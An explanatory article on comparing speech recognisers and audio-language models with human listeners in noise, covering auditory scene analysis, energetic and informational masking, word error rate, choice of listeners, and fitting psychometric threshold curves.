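# Testing speech model robustness with methods from human hearing research

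## How people follow one voice in a mixture, and what a speech model receives

When two people talk at once, their voices add together into one pressure wave at a listener's ear, and the listener has to work out which parts of that wave belong to which voice. A speech model faces the same task with a recording. Speech models include speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and audio-language models, which take in sound directly instead of a transcript. Hearing scientists have studied how people do this task for about a century. With their methods, researchers can tell whether noise covered a missed word or the listener heard it but credited it to the wrong person. Researchers can apply the same methods to speech models, where an overall error score usually doesn't show why the model missed a word.

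### Auditory scene analysis

At each instant, the pressure at the ear is the sum of the pressures from all the sources. Albert Bregman, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, points out in *Auditory Scene Analysis* (2008) that any short stretch of the wave could be split into separate sounds in an enormous number of ways. To settle on one, the listener must follow the changes over a longer stretch and rely on assumptions about which ways are plausible. Bregman had set out those assumptions at length in a 1990 book with the same title.

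Auditory scene analysis is how a listener sorts a mixture of sounds by source. A stream is a sequence of sounds that the listener hears as coming from one source, such as a voice or a series of footsteps. In Bregman's account, pitch, loudness and timbre are properties of streams rather than of the raw sound wave, because the same patch of energy can be heard as part of one voice or another. A listener who sorts the sounds wrongly may hear syllables from two people as a word that neither said.

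Some of the sorting concerns energy that arrives at the same moment. The parts of a single sound tend to start and stop together, so the auditory system assigns frequencies that begin at the same instant to one source. It also groups frequencies that are harmonically related. A voice has a fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as its pitch, and in vowels its energy lies at whole multiples of that frequency. If one voice has a fundamental of 110 Hz and another of 200 Hz, energy at 110, 220, 330 and 440 Hz fits the lower voice, and energy at 200, 400 and 600 Hz fits the higher one. When a second voice joins one that is already sounding, the earlier sound probably continues, so the listener can attribute the remaining energy to the new voice. Bregman calls this the old-plus-new heuristic.

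Bregman reports that a difference in location makes simultaneous frequencies only somewhat more likely to separate, and that unequal onsets or broken harmonic relations have a larger effect. Location is no use when the sounds arrive round a corner or from a single loudspeaker. It matters much more when the listener is following whole talkers. Bronkhorst (2015), in *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, a review of research on speech among competing talkers, cites an experiment in which 10 degrees of separation between two voices was enough for listeners to perform at their best. Part of that gain may come from better audibility rather than grouping, since moving a talker also changes the levels at the two ears.

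The listener must also link sounds across time, so that the syllables of one talker form a single stream. Listeners do this by assuming that a source changes slowly. Successive sounds that are similar in pitch, spectral shape, level or position probably come from the same source, and a synthetic voice stops sounding continuous if its pitch suddenly jumps. Much of the evidence comes from repeating sequences of pure tones, but speech is harder to link. According to Bronkhorst, listeners can separate two similar voices at every moment and still attach a word to the wrong one, because tracking a voice over time is surprisingly difficult.

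No single cue reliably shows which sounds come from the same source. A yodeller's pitch leaps within one voice, and echoes in a large hall blur when a sound begins. Bregman therefore proposes something like a vote, in which cues can support the same grouping or different ones, and the grouping with the most support wins.

All of these cues follow from the physics of sound, and Bregman, who calls this automatic sorting primitive grouping, expected to find them at work in infants and other animals. Listeners also use patterns they have learned, such as the vocabulary of their language or their own child's voice, which is usually called schema-based grouping. *Listening in complex acoustic scenes* (King and Walker, 2020) gives a spouse's voice as an example and describes evidence that people can learn a new regularity quickly and unintentionally within a single experiment. Learned knowledge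 also helps listeners recover speech sounds hidden by noise. Bronkhorst and colleagues estimated that listeners recover a hidden sound about half the time in meaningful words, but only about a fifth of the time in nonsense words.

The line between automatic and learned grouping is not sharp. Bronkhorst finds learned, or schema-based, grouping hard to study because experimenters cannot easily tell learned speech patterns from innate ones, or processing that needs attention from processing that does not. Bregman's 1990 claim that primitive grouping happens before attention is also unsettled. Brain recordings support it by showing that people watching a silent film still register one mistuned harmonic as a separate sound. But a rapid tone sequence splits into streams much less, or not at all, while listeners attend to a competing task in the other ear.

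### Cherry's experiments and selective attention

After separating the mixture into streams, a listener still needs selective attention, the ability to follow one stream and ignore the others. Modern work on selective attention to speech starts from *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech* (Cherry, 1953), which also gave the difficulty of following one voice among several its usual name, the cocktail party problem.

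Colin Cherry recorded one speaker reading two different passages and put both on the same tape. Listeners could not use location, lip movements or differences in voice to tell the passages apart, so they had only meaning, grammar and likely word order. They had to repeat one passage aloud, phrase by phrase, and could replay the tape as often as they wished. They found it very difficult, and some phrases took 10 to 20 replays, but they separated the passages almost completely. Their few mistakes tended to be likely continuations of the text.

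Cherry then composed passages from 150 newspaper clichés, such as "we are on the brink of ruin", joined by simple connecting words. Listeners could no longer separate the two passages. They would recognise a word or two and supply the whole cliché, but took clichés from both passages in roughly equal numbers. The words inside a cliché are highly predictable, but almost nothing predicts which cliché comes next, so listeners could not tell which clichés belonged to the same passage.

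The results changed completely when Cherry played a different passage to each ear. Listeners could follow whichever passage they chose and repeat it aloud as they heard it, which researchers now call shadowing. Afterwards they could say almost nothing about the passage in the other ear. They knew it was speech, nearly always noticed a change from a male to a female voice, and always noticed a pure tone. But they could not report a single word or say for certain that the language was English. When the ignored passage switched to German, a listener later assumed it had been English throughout, and some listeners mistook speech played backwards for normal speech.

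The ignored words still had some effect. In another test, Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a long delay between them, then gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all the listeners eventually recognised that the words matched, mostly when the delay was between 6 and 2 seconds. Later researchers inserted the listener's own name into the speech in the ignored ear. Bronkhorst recounts that about a third of listeners remembered hearing it, and that those listeners made more shadowing errors or lagged further behind in the seconds that followed. This suggests that their attention had moved.

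Researchers still disagree about how far the brain processes speech a person ignores. It is easier to show that the brain favors the attended voice. King and Walker describe recordings from the auditory cortex in which that voice dominates the response to a mixture so strongly that researchers can reconstruct it as if it had been playing alone.

### Two kinds of masking

In hearing research, the target is the sound the listener is trying to understand, and a masker is a sound that interferes with it. Interference takes two forms.

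Energetic masking happens when the masker covers the target at the same time and frequency, so the target's detail is lost at the ear. For example, a blender switched on while a friend is speaking can drown out half the sentence. The listener can't recover the missing words by concentrating, but may guess them from the rest of the sentence.

Informational masking is interference that remains even when the target sound is audible, because the listener confuses it with the masker (the competing sound) or cannot select it. For example, a waiter reads back a customer's order while someone with a similar voice orders at the next table. The customer can hear both voices but confuses them, and agrees to the wrong dish.

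A competing talker usually causes both energetic and informational masking. The energetic part is often smaller than it seems, because speech concentrates its energy in scattered patches of time and frequency and leaves gaps between them. A glimpse is a small region in which the target is stronger than the masker, and Bronkhorst notes that many glimpses remain when speech is mixed with other speech. In *Informational and energetic masking effects in multitalker speech perception*, Brungart (2005) restricts informational masking to maskers that resemble the target, and concludes that it matters far more when speech competes with speech than when speech competes with noise. King and Walker use a broader definition that includes unpredictable noise that captures the listener's attention.

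That disagreement is possible because researchers define informational masking as whatever interference reduced audibility does not explain. *Noises on*, a review of how the brain deals with acoustic noise, calls the division between this and reduced audibility "perhaps a simplification", since the neural response to a sound is not instantaneous and two sounds may interfere without overlapping exactly. The distinction is still useful for testing because the remedies differ. Turning the target up helps against the noise of a blender, but when the competing sound is a similar voice, a listener may gain more from knowing where the target is or who is speaking. Experimenters have designed competing sounds that separate the two effects.

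### Signal-to-noise ratio and word error rate

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the level of the target minus the total level of the maskers, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the target is as strong as all the maskers combined, and at negative values it is weaker. In theory the SNR at a typical cocktail party is around 0 dB. Bronkhorst expects listeners to understand sentences easily at that level, and isolated words somewhat less well.

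Decibels are logarithmic, so levels do not add like ordinary numbers. Doubling the power of a sound raises its level by 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB. If a target talker and two maskers each have a level of 60 dB, the two maskers together have twice the power of one, so their combined level is 63 dB and the SNR is 60 − 63 = −3 dB. Four such maskers have a combined level of 66 dB, which gives an SNR of −6 dB. In general, N unrelated maskers that are each as loud as the target give an SNR of −10 × log₁₀(N).

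Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, report the same two values but set their sound levels by a different measure, the target-to-masker ratio. This ratio compares the target with each masker separately, and it is 0 dB in both cases. Anyone comparing a model's score with published human results needs to know which measure the experimenters used, because otherwise the comparison may be off by 3 or 6 dB.

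For the output of a speech recogniser the standard measure is word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a person says "please turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser returns "turn the chicken light off now". It has deleted "please", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "now". Three errors over six spoken words make a word error rate of 50%. People make errors too. The closed captions in one of NIST's collections had a word error rate of 10.3%.

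Word error rate can give the same score to very different results when two people talk at once. Suppose the target talker says six words while a second person says six others. If the recogniser transcribes both sentences perfectly, one after the other, it has captured the target completely, but the six extra words count as insertions and the word error rate is 100%. If it transcribes only the second person's sentence, and no word happens to match the target, the six substitutions also give 100%. This error is a source confusion, an answer taken from the wrong talker. A transcript of six unrelated words would score 100% as well.

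Ordinary benchmarks similarly mix causes of error. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter, list error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% for clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% for dinner parties. Dinner-party recordings have distant microphones, casual speech and people talking over one another, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributes to the higher error rate.

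### What a speech model receives

Cherry asked on what principles an engineer could design a machine to separate two spoken messages. Most current speech models have no part dedicated to separating voices. They convert the sound wave into numbers in a few fixed steps and learn the rest of the processing during training.

In the first step, sampling, a converter measures the microphone signal at regular intervals, 16,000 times a second in many speech datasets and 8,000 times a second in older telephone recordings. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so the two kinds stop at 8,000 Hz and 4,000 Hz, while a young adult can hear up to nearly 20,000 Hz.

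The recording usually has one channel. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Speech Separation*, write such a mixture as

x = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_C + n

where x is the recording, each s is the signal of one of C talkers, and n is background noise. This is the same sum that reaches an ear, but a person normally has two ears and therefore two different sums to compare. Li and colleagues name the lack of spatial information as a particular difficulty of single-channel input. For people the loss can be large. Bronkhorst reports that placing the sources apart in space can lower the SNR at which listeners understand half of the sentences by up to 10 dB. A person in a room and a model with a one-channel file are therefore not doing the same task, even when the talkers and their levels are identical.

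The next step is to compute a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of the sound at each time and frequency. Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, computes one column of the grid every 10 milliseconds from a 25-millisecond window. Each column typically has 80 or 128 frequency bands, spaced on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception and gives finer detail to low frequencies. The inner ear does something roughly similar. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe its basilar membrane as a bank of mechanical filters, each tuned to its own frequency band.

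The grid stores the logarithm of the energy. Where one voice is 10 dB stronger than another, the two together are on average only about 0.4 dB stronger than the louder voice alone, so the louder voice almost entirely determines the value of that cell. Bronkhorst describes the same winner-takes-all effect in human hearing, where the auditory system also compresses intensity. A speech model thus receives glimpses of the target much as a listener does, and energetic masking has a direct counterpart in its input. However, the grid does not mark which cells belong to which voice.

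An encoder, the part of the neural network that processes the sound, then converts the grid into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. In Whisper, the first layers slide small filters along the time axis. Each filter covers about 40 milliseconds of speech, long enough to catch features such as the closure of the lips in a "p". Later layers form a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and combine information over longer stretches. The encoder has no built-in rule that frequencies that start together come from the same source. If a model uses this cue, it learned to do so from its training recordings. The distinction between built-in and learned grouping in human hearing therefore has no obvious equivalent in these models, and only tests can show which cues a given model uses.

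In a speech recogniser such as Whisper, a decoder turns these vectors into text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text so far. How likely words are to follow one another therefore affects the transcript, as it affected Cherry's listeners. This can lead the decoder to restore a hidden word or to supply a plausible wrong one.

Many voice assistants have used a recogniser of this kind to produce a transcript, which an ordinary language model then answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this arrangement loses acoustic information and adds delay. The loss is serious when two people have spoken, because if the transcript runs their words together without labels, the language model has no pitch, location or tone of voice to separate them by.

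An audio-language model passes sound to its language model without a transcript, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. Some models use continuous features. A small adapter network converts the encoder's vectors into the same form as word vectors, and the language model takes in both together. Others use discrete tokens, replacing each stretch of sound with the closest entry in a fixed inventory, and the language model treats these entries as additional vocabulary. Hybrid models combine the two. Continuous features keep more acoustic detail, while tokens carry meaning more compactly. A model that uses tokens might therefore lose fine differences between two similar voices before they reach its language model, though that would depend on the inventory and needs testing model by model.

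Because an audio-language model receives the sound directly, a user can also refer to the voices in an instruction, for example by asking what the woman said or what the person who spoke first wanted. A plain recogniser usually takes no such request, so a tester has to decide in advance what it should write when two people speak. Kidd and colleagues point out that listeners in human experiments likewise need a cue, such as a name at the start of the sentence, to know which voice is the target.

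"Attention" means different things for transformers and for people. For each position in a sequence, a transformer's attention component computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the vectors there. The network does this many times in parallel in each layer. People have limited capacity, so when they selectively attend to one voice, they take in less of another. A transformer can put large weights on both talkers at once, and a large weight on one of them does not establish that the answer will come from that talker's words. Evidence of selection has to come from behaviour, as it did for Cherry. The tester names a talker, asks what that talker said, and checks whose words the model returns.

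## Deciding what the human comparison is for, and collecting it

Researchers compare speech models with human listeners for three purposes. Listeners' accuracy can serve as a target for the model. Their pattern of right and wrong answers, compared with the model's, can show whether the model relies on the same cues as people. Listeners can also stand in for users, who have to notice the model's mistakes. Each purpose needs different data, and a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others. For example, a model can get more words right than people do and still make mistakes that a user is unlikely to catch.

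### Three uses of human listeners

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) used people as a standard to see how much speech recognisers still had to improve. He collected error rates for both on six sets of recordings. On strings of spoken digits, the best recogniser of the time got 0.72% of the strings wrong and people got 0.009% wrong. To use people as a standard, researchers need an overall accuracy score from people who hear the same recordings as the model and whose performance represents the level it is meant to reach.

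That level depends heavily on who listens. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the muscles used in speech. Eight strangers transcribed 25 of the speaker's utterances. Their average character error rate, which is word error rate counted in characters, was 1.182, or more than one error per character. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.708, and the best of them, at 0.423, had a lower error rate than the recogniser. A recogniser that only matched the strangers would be useless to this speaker, so the assistants are the meaningful standard.

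The second use is diagnostic. The researcher changes one cue at a time and compares how the scores of people and models change. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on 300 English sentences from speakers with US and Mexican Spanish accents. Some sentences made the last word easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and others ended in an unlikely word such as "nose". The researchers also cut out the last words and played them alone. People did better than the models on these isolated words. Hearing the whole sentence helped people only when it made the last word predictable, but it helped the models somewhat even when it did not. The researchers suggest that Whisper may have had few single-word recordings in its training data, or may need a longer stretch of sound than people do. A test with only whole sentences would have missed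 the models' disadvantage on isolated words, which matters for a device that takes one-word commands.

Diagnostic data must include each listener's answer to each item, because an average hides the pattern. The data should also show how well people agree with one another, since a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree among themselves. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) uses human agreement as a ceiling in testing sound symbolism, the tendency to link certain speech sounds with qualities such as roundness. For ratings of made-up words, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.843, and the highest-scoring of the four audio-only models reached 0.415.

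Comparing the parts of the spectrogram that humans and recognisers rely on gives a more detailed diagnosis. In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, Trinh and Mandel look for the points in time and frequency that tend to be audible when a listener recognises a noisy utterance correctly. Repeating this with a recogniser shows whether it depends on the same points.

Sometimes the pattern of results across tasks matters more than the level of accuracy. People usually find it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one sound alone, but *SonicBench* (2026) found no such advantage in the 36 systems it covered. Its three human participants were too few to measure human accuracy well, but earlier research on hearing supports the pattern in people.

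When people stand in for the user, the researcher has to measure whether they notice errors in the transcript. Participants should hear the original sound only if the product's users would. They should not know which transcripts are wrong, and some transcripts should be correct as controls, because otherwise a person who flags everything would appear to notice every error. Tests of whether listeners notice hidden sounds need similar controls.

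A model can be more accurate than a person and still fail this third use. Suppose a talker says 100 words in heavy noise. A person writes down 80 of them correctly and leaves 20 blanks. A recogniser gets 90 right and replaces the other 10 with plausible wrong words. Its word error rate is 10%, against 20% for the person. But the person's blanks show a reader where to ask the talker to repeat something, while nothing in the recogniser's transcript marks its ten errors.

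### Who is more accurate in noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with two recognisers, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper (base and large versions). They played sentences at several SNRs in pub noise and in speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the same average frequency content as speech. In some recordings the talker wore a face mask.

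People did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the base version of Whisper. Whisper large-v3 did better than people in speech-shaped noise, whether or not the speaker wore a mask, but only equalled them in pub noise. Pub noise leaves more glimpses of the target speech than steady noise does, but it usually contains voices that may distract listeners, and we can't tell from these scores which effect mattered more.

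The sentences gave little help from context. In *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's account of the study, Chodroff says it was hard to predict any word from the ones before it. That fits the finding that Whisper does better when given a whole sentence, even when the words are unpredictable. Whisper large-v3 had also trained on more than 500 years of speech, compared with 960 hours for wav2vec 2.0.

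A recogniser and a listener can be equally accurate but understand different words. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, tested four recognisers on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language, to see whether a recogniser could replace slow, expensive human transcribers in measuring how intelligible speech is. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially at lower SNRs. A teacher therefore could not rely on Whisper's errors to show which of a student's words other people would miss.

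de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked a similar question about speech enhancement, software that removes noise from recordings. Twenty listeners transcribed clean speech, noisy speech at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB, and the output of five enhancement programs. Each person transcribed three recordings from each of these seven conditions. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, for four of the conditions. NCSN++M and SGMSE+ are the enhancement programs that gave listeners their best and worst scores on enhanced speech.

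| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Base (multilingual) | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |

Parakeet and the large Whisper models beat the listeners in every condition. The paper claims the same for all the Whisper models, but in its own figures the multilingual Whisper Base does slightly worse than people on noisy speech and falls further behind them on the output of two enhancement programs.

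The direction of change is more useful than the ranking. All five programs made noisy speech harder for people to understand and harder for Whisper and Parakeet to transcribe, but four of the five made it easier for wav2vec 2.0. A developer who used wav2vec 2.0 to judge those four programs would wrongly conclude that they helped listeners. Whisper and Parakeet scored higher than people did, but their accuracy followed human accuracy more closely than wav2vec 2.0's did. The correlation with human accuracy on individual recordings was 0.85 for Whisper Large v3 Turbo and 0.73 for wav2vec 2.0.

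Other recent comparisons give a mixed picture:

- **German and reverberation:** Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, found that the largest Whisper model performed like a mildly hearing-impaired person on unpredictable US English sentences in noise. It did worse in German, and in reverberant rooms it needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than people did to get half the words right.
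- **Dutch:** Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, found recognisers and native Dutch listeners about equally good at recognising children, older adults and Flemish speakers.
- **Damaged radio speech:** In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people beat Google's recogniser at picking out New Jersey licence plates from recordings with transmission errors. Their lead grew as the bursts of errors got longer. A licence plate offers almost no context from which to guess a missing character.

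The largest reported gap between people and models comes from *Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, July 2025). Its "auditory Turing test" uses overlapping, noisy, distorted and hidden speech, including audio CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o audio, solved 9 of 131 clips, or 6.9%, while people solved 52%. But the human figure comes from nine volunteers who attempted 23 challenges, so people and models did not take the same test. The volunteers' individual scores ranged from 30% to 83%. The 917 "challenges" in the abstract are the 131 clips multiplied by seven models, and elsewhere the paper calls human performance near-perfect, which does not match 52%. The results do show that these models did very badly on these clips.

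Several of the tested models are now out of date. People outperformed wav2vec 2.0, but that model dates from 2020, so the result is now weak evidence about current recognisers. Noever and McKee mostly tested small versions of Whisper, which are much weaker than the large ones. Newer models have superseded GPT-4o audio. Whisper large-v3, from 2023, remains a common baseline, but Parakeet slightly outscored its Turbo version on the noisy speech in the enhancement study. *Hearing Like Humans?* includes newer audio-language models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-Audio-1.5, but it tests them on sound symbolism rather than on understanding speech in noise.

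### Errors that users can and cannot notice

Patman and Chodroff also found that people and recognisers made different kinds of errors. According to UZH, listeners almost always wrote grammatical text, but often wrote a fragment instead of filling in every part of the sentence. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper usually produced full grammatical sentences, but was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

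Gibberish lowers accuracy, but readers can tell that something is wrong. They can also notice many ordinary errors, and can work out the original words behind some of them. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the example of "a millimeter" transcribed as "Miller made her", which a reader can work out by saying it aloud. In another of its examples, the talker says "Captain Lake did not look at all like a London dandy now", but the transcript contains a fluent question about somebody called Annabel. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning text that reads naturally but has no basis in the sound. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) also contrasts typical errors, which often keep the meaning, with fluent fabrications, which change it.

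Hallucinations are much more common when nobody is speaking than in ordinary speech, where they are rare. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, with a higher rate in recordings with long pauses. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. The paper also cites Barański and colleagues, who gave Whisper large-v3 recordings without speech and found that it produced text for 40.3% of them.

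A fluent error in 1% of transcripts barely changes an average word error rate, so a model could make such errors and still easily beat people on accuracy. Counting these errors doesn't show how many users would miss, because some are easier to notice than others. A doctor may spot an invented drug name at once but overlook an invented "not". To measure how many are missed, researchers have to show the transcripts to people like the intended users and count the errors they flag.

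### Whether models should be human-like

One argument for human-like models is that they could replace some listening tests, but this works only within the range where someone has checked the model against listeners. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) used a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 instead of listeners to judge how well people follow speeded-up speech. In a pilot test, people's and the recogniser's scores fell together as playback got faster, with a correlation of 0.99. When playback slowed down, the recogniser's accuracy fell much more than people's did.

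A second argument is about what users expect. People know from experience when another person is likely to mishear them, and they speak louder or repeat themselves. That habit still works with a model that fails in the same conditions. But if the model fails in a quiet room because of a sound nobody noticed, the user has no reason to check the result.

One argument against making speech recognisers err like people is that it conflicts with their purpose. De Oliveira and colleagues say that speech recognition aims to perform as well as possible, not to mimic human transcription. A person with hearing loss who uses live captions, for example, wants them to be right where human hearing fails, so copying human errors would make the captions worse.

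Both arguments can be right because they concern different properties. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model gives the answer that most people give to an auditory illusion, and treats the result as a description that may be good or bad depending on the task. A model should share the illusion if its job is to predict what an audience will hear, but not if its job is to measure a note's true pitch. For transcription, the most useful human habit to copy is leaving a gap when the sound is unclear. A recogniser could do this and still get more words right than any listener.

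### Choosing the listeners

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in AI evaluation need to be more rigorous and transparent, and provide a checklist for reporting them. The first thing to report is who took part. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) likewise advises researchers to name their reference population instead of treating one group's results as universal.

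*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The study compared Whisper and TurboScribe, a commercial transcription service, with three groups of native Arabic speakers. Twenty had normal sight and reported normal hearing, ten were blind, and ten had hearing loss. They heard 40 scripted sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft, at SNRs of +10, +5, −5 and −10 dB. Blind listeners made the fewest errors and listeners with hearing loss made the most. A recogniser could therefore make fewer errors than one group and more than another on the same recordings.

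The groups also differed in average age (21, 26 and 31), and all the blind listeners were men. Aldholmi had no hearing tests to confirm the type or severity of the hearing loss. The listeners with hearing loss took off their hearing aids, which may be reasonable in a study of unaided hearing but does not represent how they normally listen. A company testing captions for people with hearing loss should let them keep their hearing aids on.

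Native speakers are the usual choice for a general standard of human performance in noise, because a second language is harder to follow in noise. If the intended users are mostly non-native speakers, the test needs to include them as well. Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues (1996), in *Benchmarking human performance for continuous speech recognition*, found that familiarity with the subject played a crucial role in human scores, so students and nurses might perform very differently on a recording of a ward round.

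A hearing test is the best way to establish normal hearing. If that isn't possible, researchers can at least test each person on clean recordings. In the enhancement study, every participant got more than 90% of the clean words right, so poor typing or weak English is unlikely to explain their errors in noise. Diagnostic tests may justify selecting listeners more strictly. For the illusion benchmark, researchers recruited 20 people with absolute pitch, who can name a note without a reference, so that mistakes in naming notes would not look like illusions, though such listeners would not represent ordinary users well.

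Headphones keep the room's echoes out of the test. If the model receives one channel, both ears should receive it too. Online tests give researchers less control. *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise* found that even the best group of web listeners scored well below laboratory listeners. Web listeners are therefore risky as a standard of accuracy, because their lower scores make the model look better by comparison. But they still often agreed on the same wrong word, and those shared confusions are useful for diagnosis.

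The number of listeners limits how precise the result can be. With nine people, Noever and McKee's 95% confidence interval ran from 40% to 64%.

### Replays, guessing and scoring

To make the comparison fair, Aldholmi let people replay each sentence as often as they liked before answering, since a recogniser receives the whole recording and a listener normally hears it once. Aldholmi acknowledges that replays also give people time to learn the talker's voice and think about likely words. Replays therefore suit a test of how much information a careful person can extract from a recording, but not a test of how well people understand speech they hear only once, such as a boarding announcement. Researchers can measure both by recording one answer after the first hearing and another after any replays.

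Instructions about guessing affect the kinds of error people make. In the enhancement study, listeners marked incomprehensible speech with a special tag. Aldholmi asked people to repeat what they heard, and reports that they mostly left words out, while the recognisers more often substituted or inserted words. The instructions may explain part of that difference, because people who must guess every word will leave fewer gaps. It is better to ask people for their best guess at every word and a rating of how sure they are. An audio-language model can receive the same instruction, but if the comparison is with a plain recogniser, researchers should report that only the people could choose to leave gaps.

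Scoring choices can matter as much as the recordings. Lippmann warns that researchers sometimes halve the human error rate by correcting spelling or by taking a majority vote among several listeners. A score from such a vote should not be used to represent one person's ability. In the digit test, 26 listeners first heard an artificially degraded version of the recordings and got 0.105% of the strings wrong on average. A vote among three of them lowered this to 0.01%.

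Transcripts from people and models also need the same clean-up. When de Oliveira and colleagues counted punctuation, two recognisers that do not produce any lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. A few extreme failures can also distort an average. Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and in the worst case its word accuracy was −2,061%, or about 22 errors for every word spoken. The researchers set negative accuracies to zero. Without that step, the correlation between people and the English-only Whisper Base on individual recordings was 0.32 instead of 0.82. The step makes sense for a correlation, but the report should still count the extreme failures, since a user would see them.

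Whoever scores the answers should not know which group or model produced them. In Aldholmi's study, a research assistant transcribed the spoken answers, the experimenter checked the work, and an independent phonetician reviewed the results. Of the three, only the experimenter knew whose answers they were, and nobody calculated how often the scorers agreed. Topbas and Goehring, in *Automated scoring of speech audiometry for cochlear implant listeners using artificial intelligence*, explore using recognisers to transcribe spoken answers, alongside four human scorers. This could save a lot of work, but the recogniser under test should not also score the people it is compared with. *Hearing Like Humans?* used a language model to extract the chosen answer from each reply and checked 500 replies per experiment by hand.

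Some researchers reuse human scores from earlier studies instead of collecting new data. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* describes why this is difficult for speech processed to simulate a cochlear implant. Earlier studies differed in their processing, sentences, noise and hours of practice, so the researchers ran Whisper again under the conditions of two of them. Rerunning the model this way is a reasonable fallback when the original study describes its method in enough detail.

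Published scores also need checking before anyone uses them as a baseline, and Aldholmi's are inconsistent. At −10 dB, the loudest noise, listeners with normal sight and hearing have an overall word error rate of 40%, but their rates are 32% for commands and 18% for questions, the two sentence types. The overall rate must lie between those two. Whisper's scores have the same problem, with 45% overall but 25% for commands and 20% for questions. People do better than Whisper on the overall figures, but a simple average of the two sentence types puts Whisper slightly ahead, at 22.5% against 25%.

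The rates for each kind of error also don't add up to the overall error rates. For listeners with normal sight and hearing, omissions, substitutions and insertions total 37% when averaged over all noise levels, but the overall error rates average 20.5%. The three human groups rank in the same order in both sets of scores, and people's tendency to omit words agrees with Patman and Chodroff. The size of the gap between people and recognisers will remain unknown until someone recalculates it from the raw data, which Aldholmi offers to share.

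## Measuring a threshold in noise

A model's average error rate on noisy speech depends on how noisy the tester made the recordings. Hearing researchers avoid this problem by measuring how many words a listener gets right at each of several signal-to-noise ratios and fitting a curve, called a psychometric function, to the results. The table shows why the curve matters, using invented scores for two models.

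| SNR | Model A, words correct | Model B, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| −9 dB | 12% | 32% |
| −6 dB | 30% | 41% |
| −3 dB | 57% | 49% |
| 0 dB | 80% | 57% |
| Average | 45% | 45% |

The averages are identical, but a user in a moderately noisy café would do much better with Model A. The ranking also depends on which levels the tester included. Model A leads by 56% to 49% without the −9 dB recordings, and Model B leads by 41% to 33% without the 0 dB recordings.

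### Fitting the curve

A common choice for the curve is the logistic function:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x50)))

Here p(x) is the proportion of words correct at an SNR of x, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. When x equals x50, the exponential term is 1 and p is one half, so x50 is the speech reception threshold. The curve is steepest there, with a slope of k/4.

Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line, k(x − x50). For Model A, the four scores become −1.99, −0.85, 0.28 and 1.39. The best-fitting line rises by about 0.375 per dB and crosses zero at −3.7 dB, which is Model A's threshold. The curve's slope there is 0.375/4, or about 9 percentage points per dB. If the tester drops the −9 dB recordings, the threshold is still −3.7 dB.

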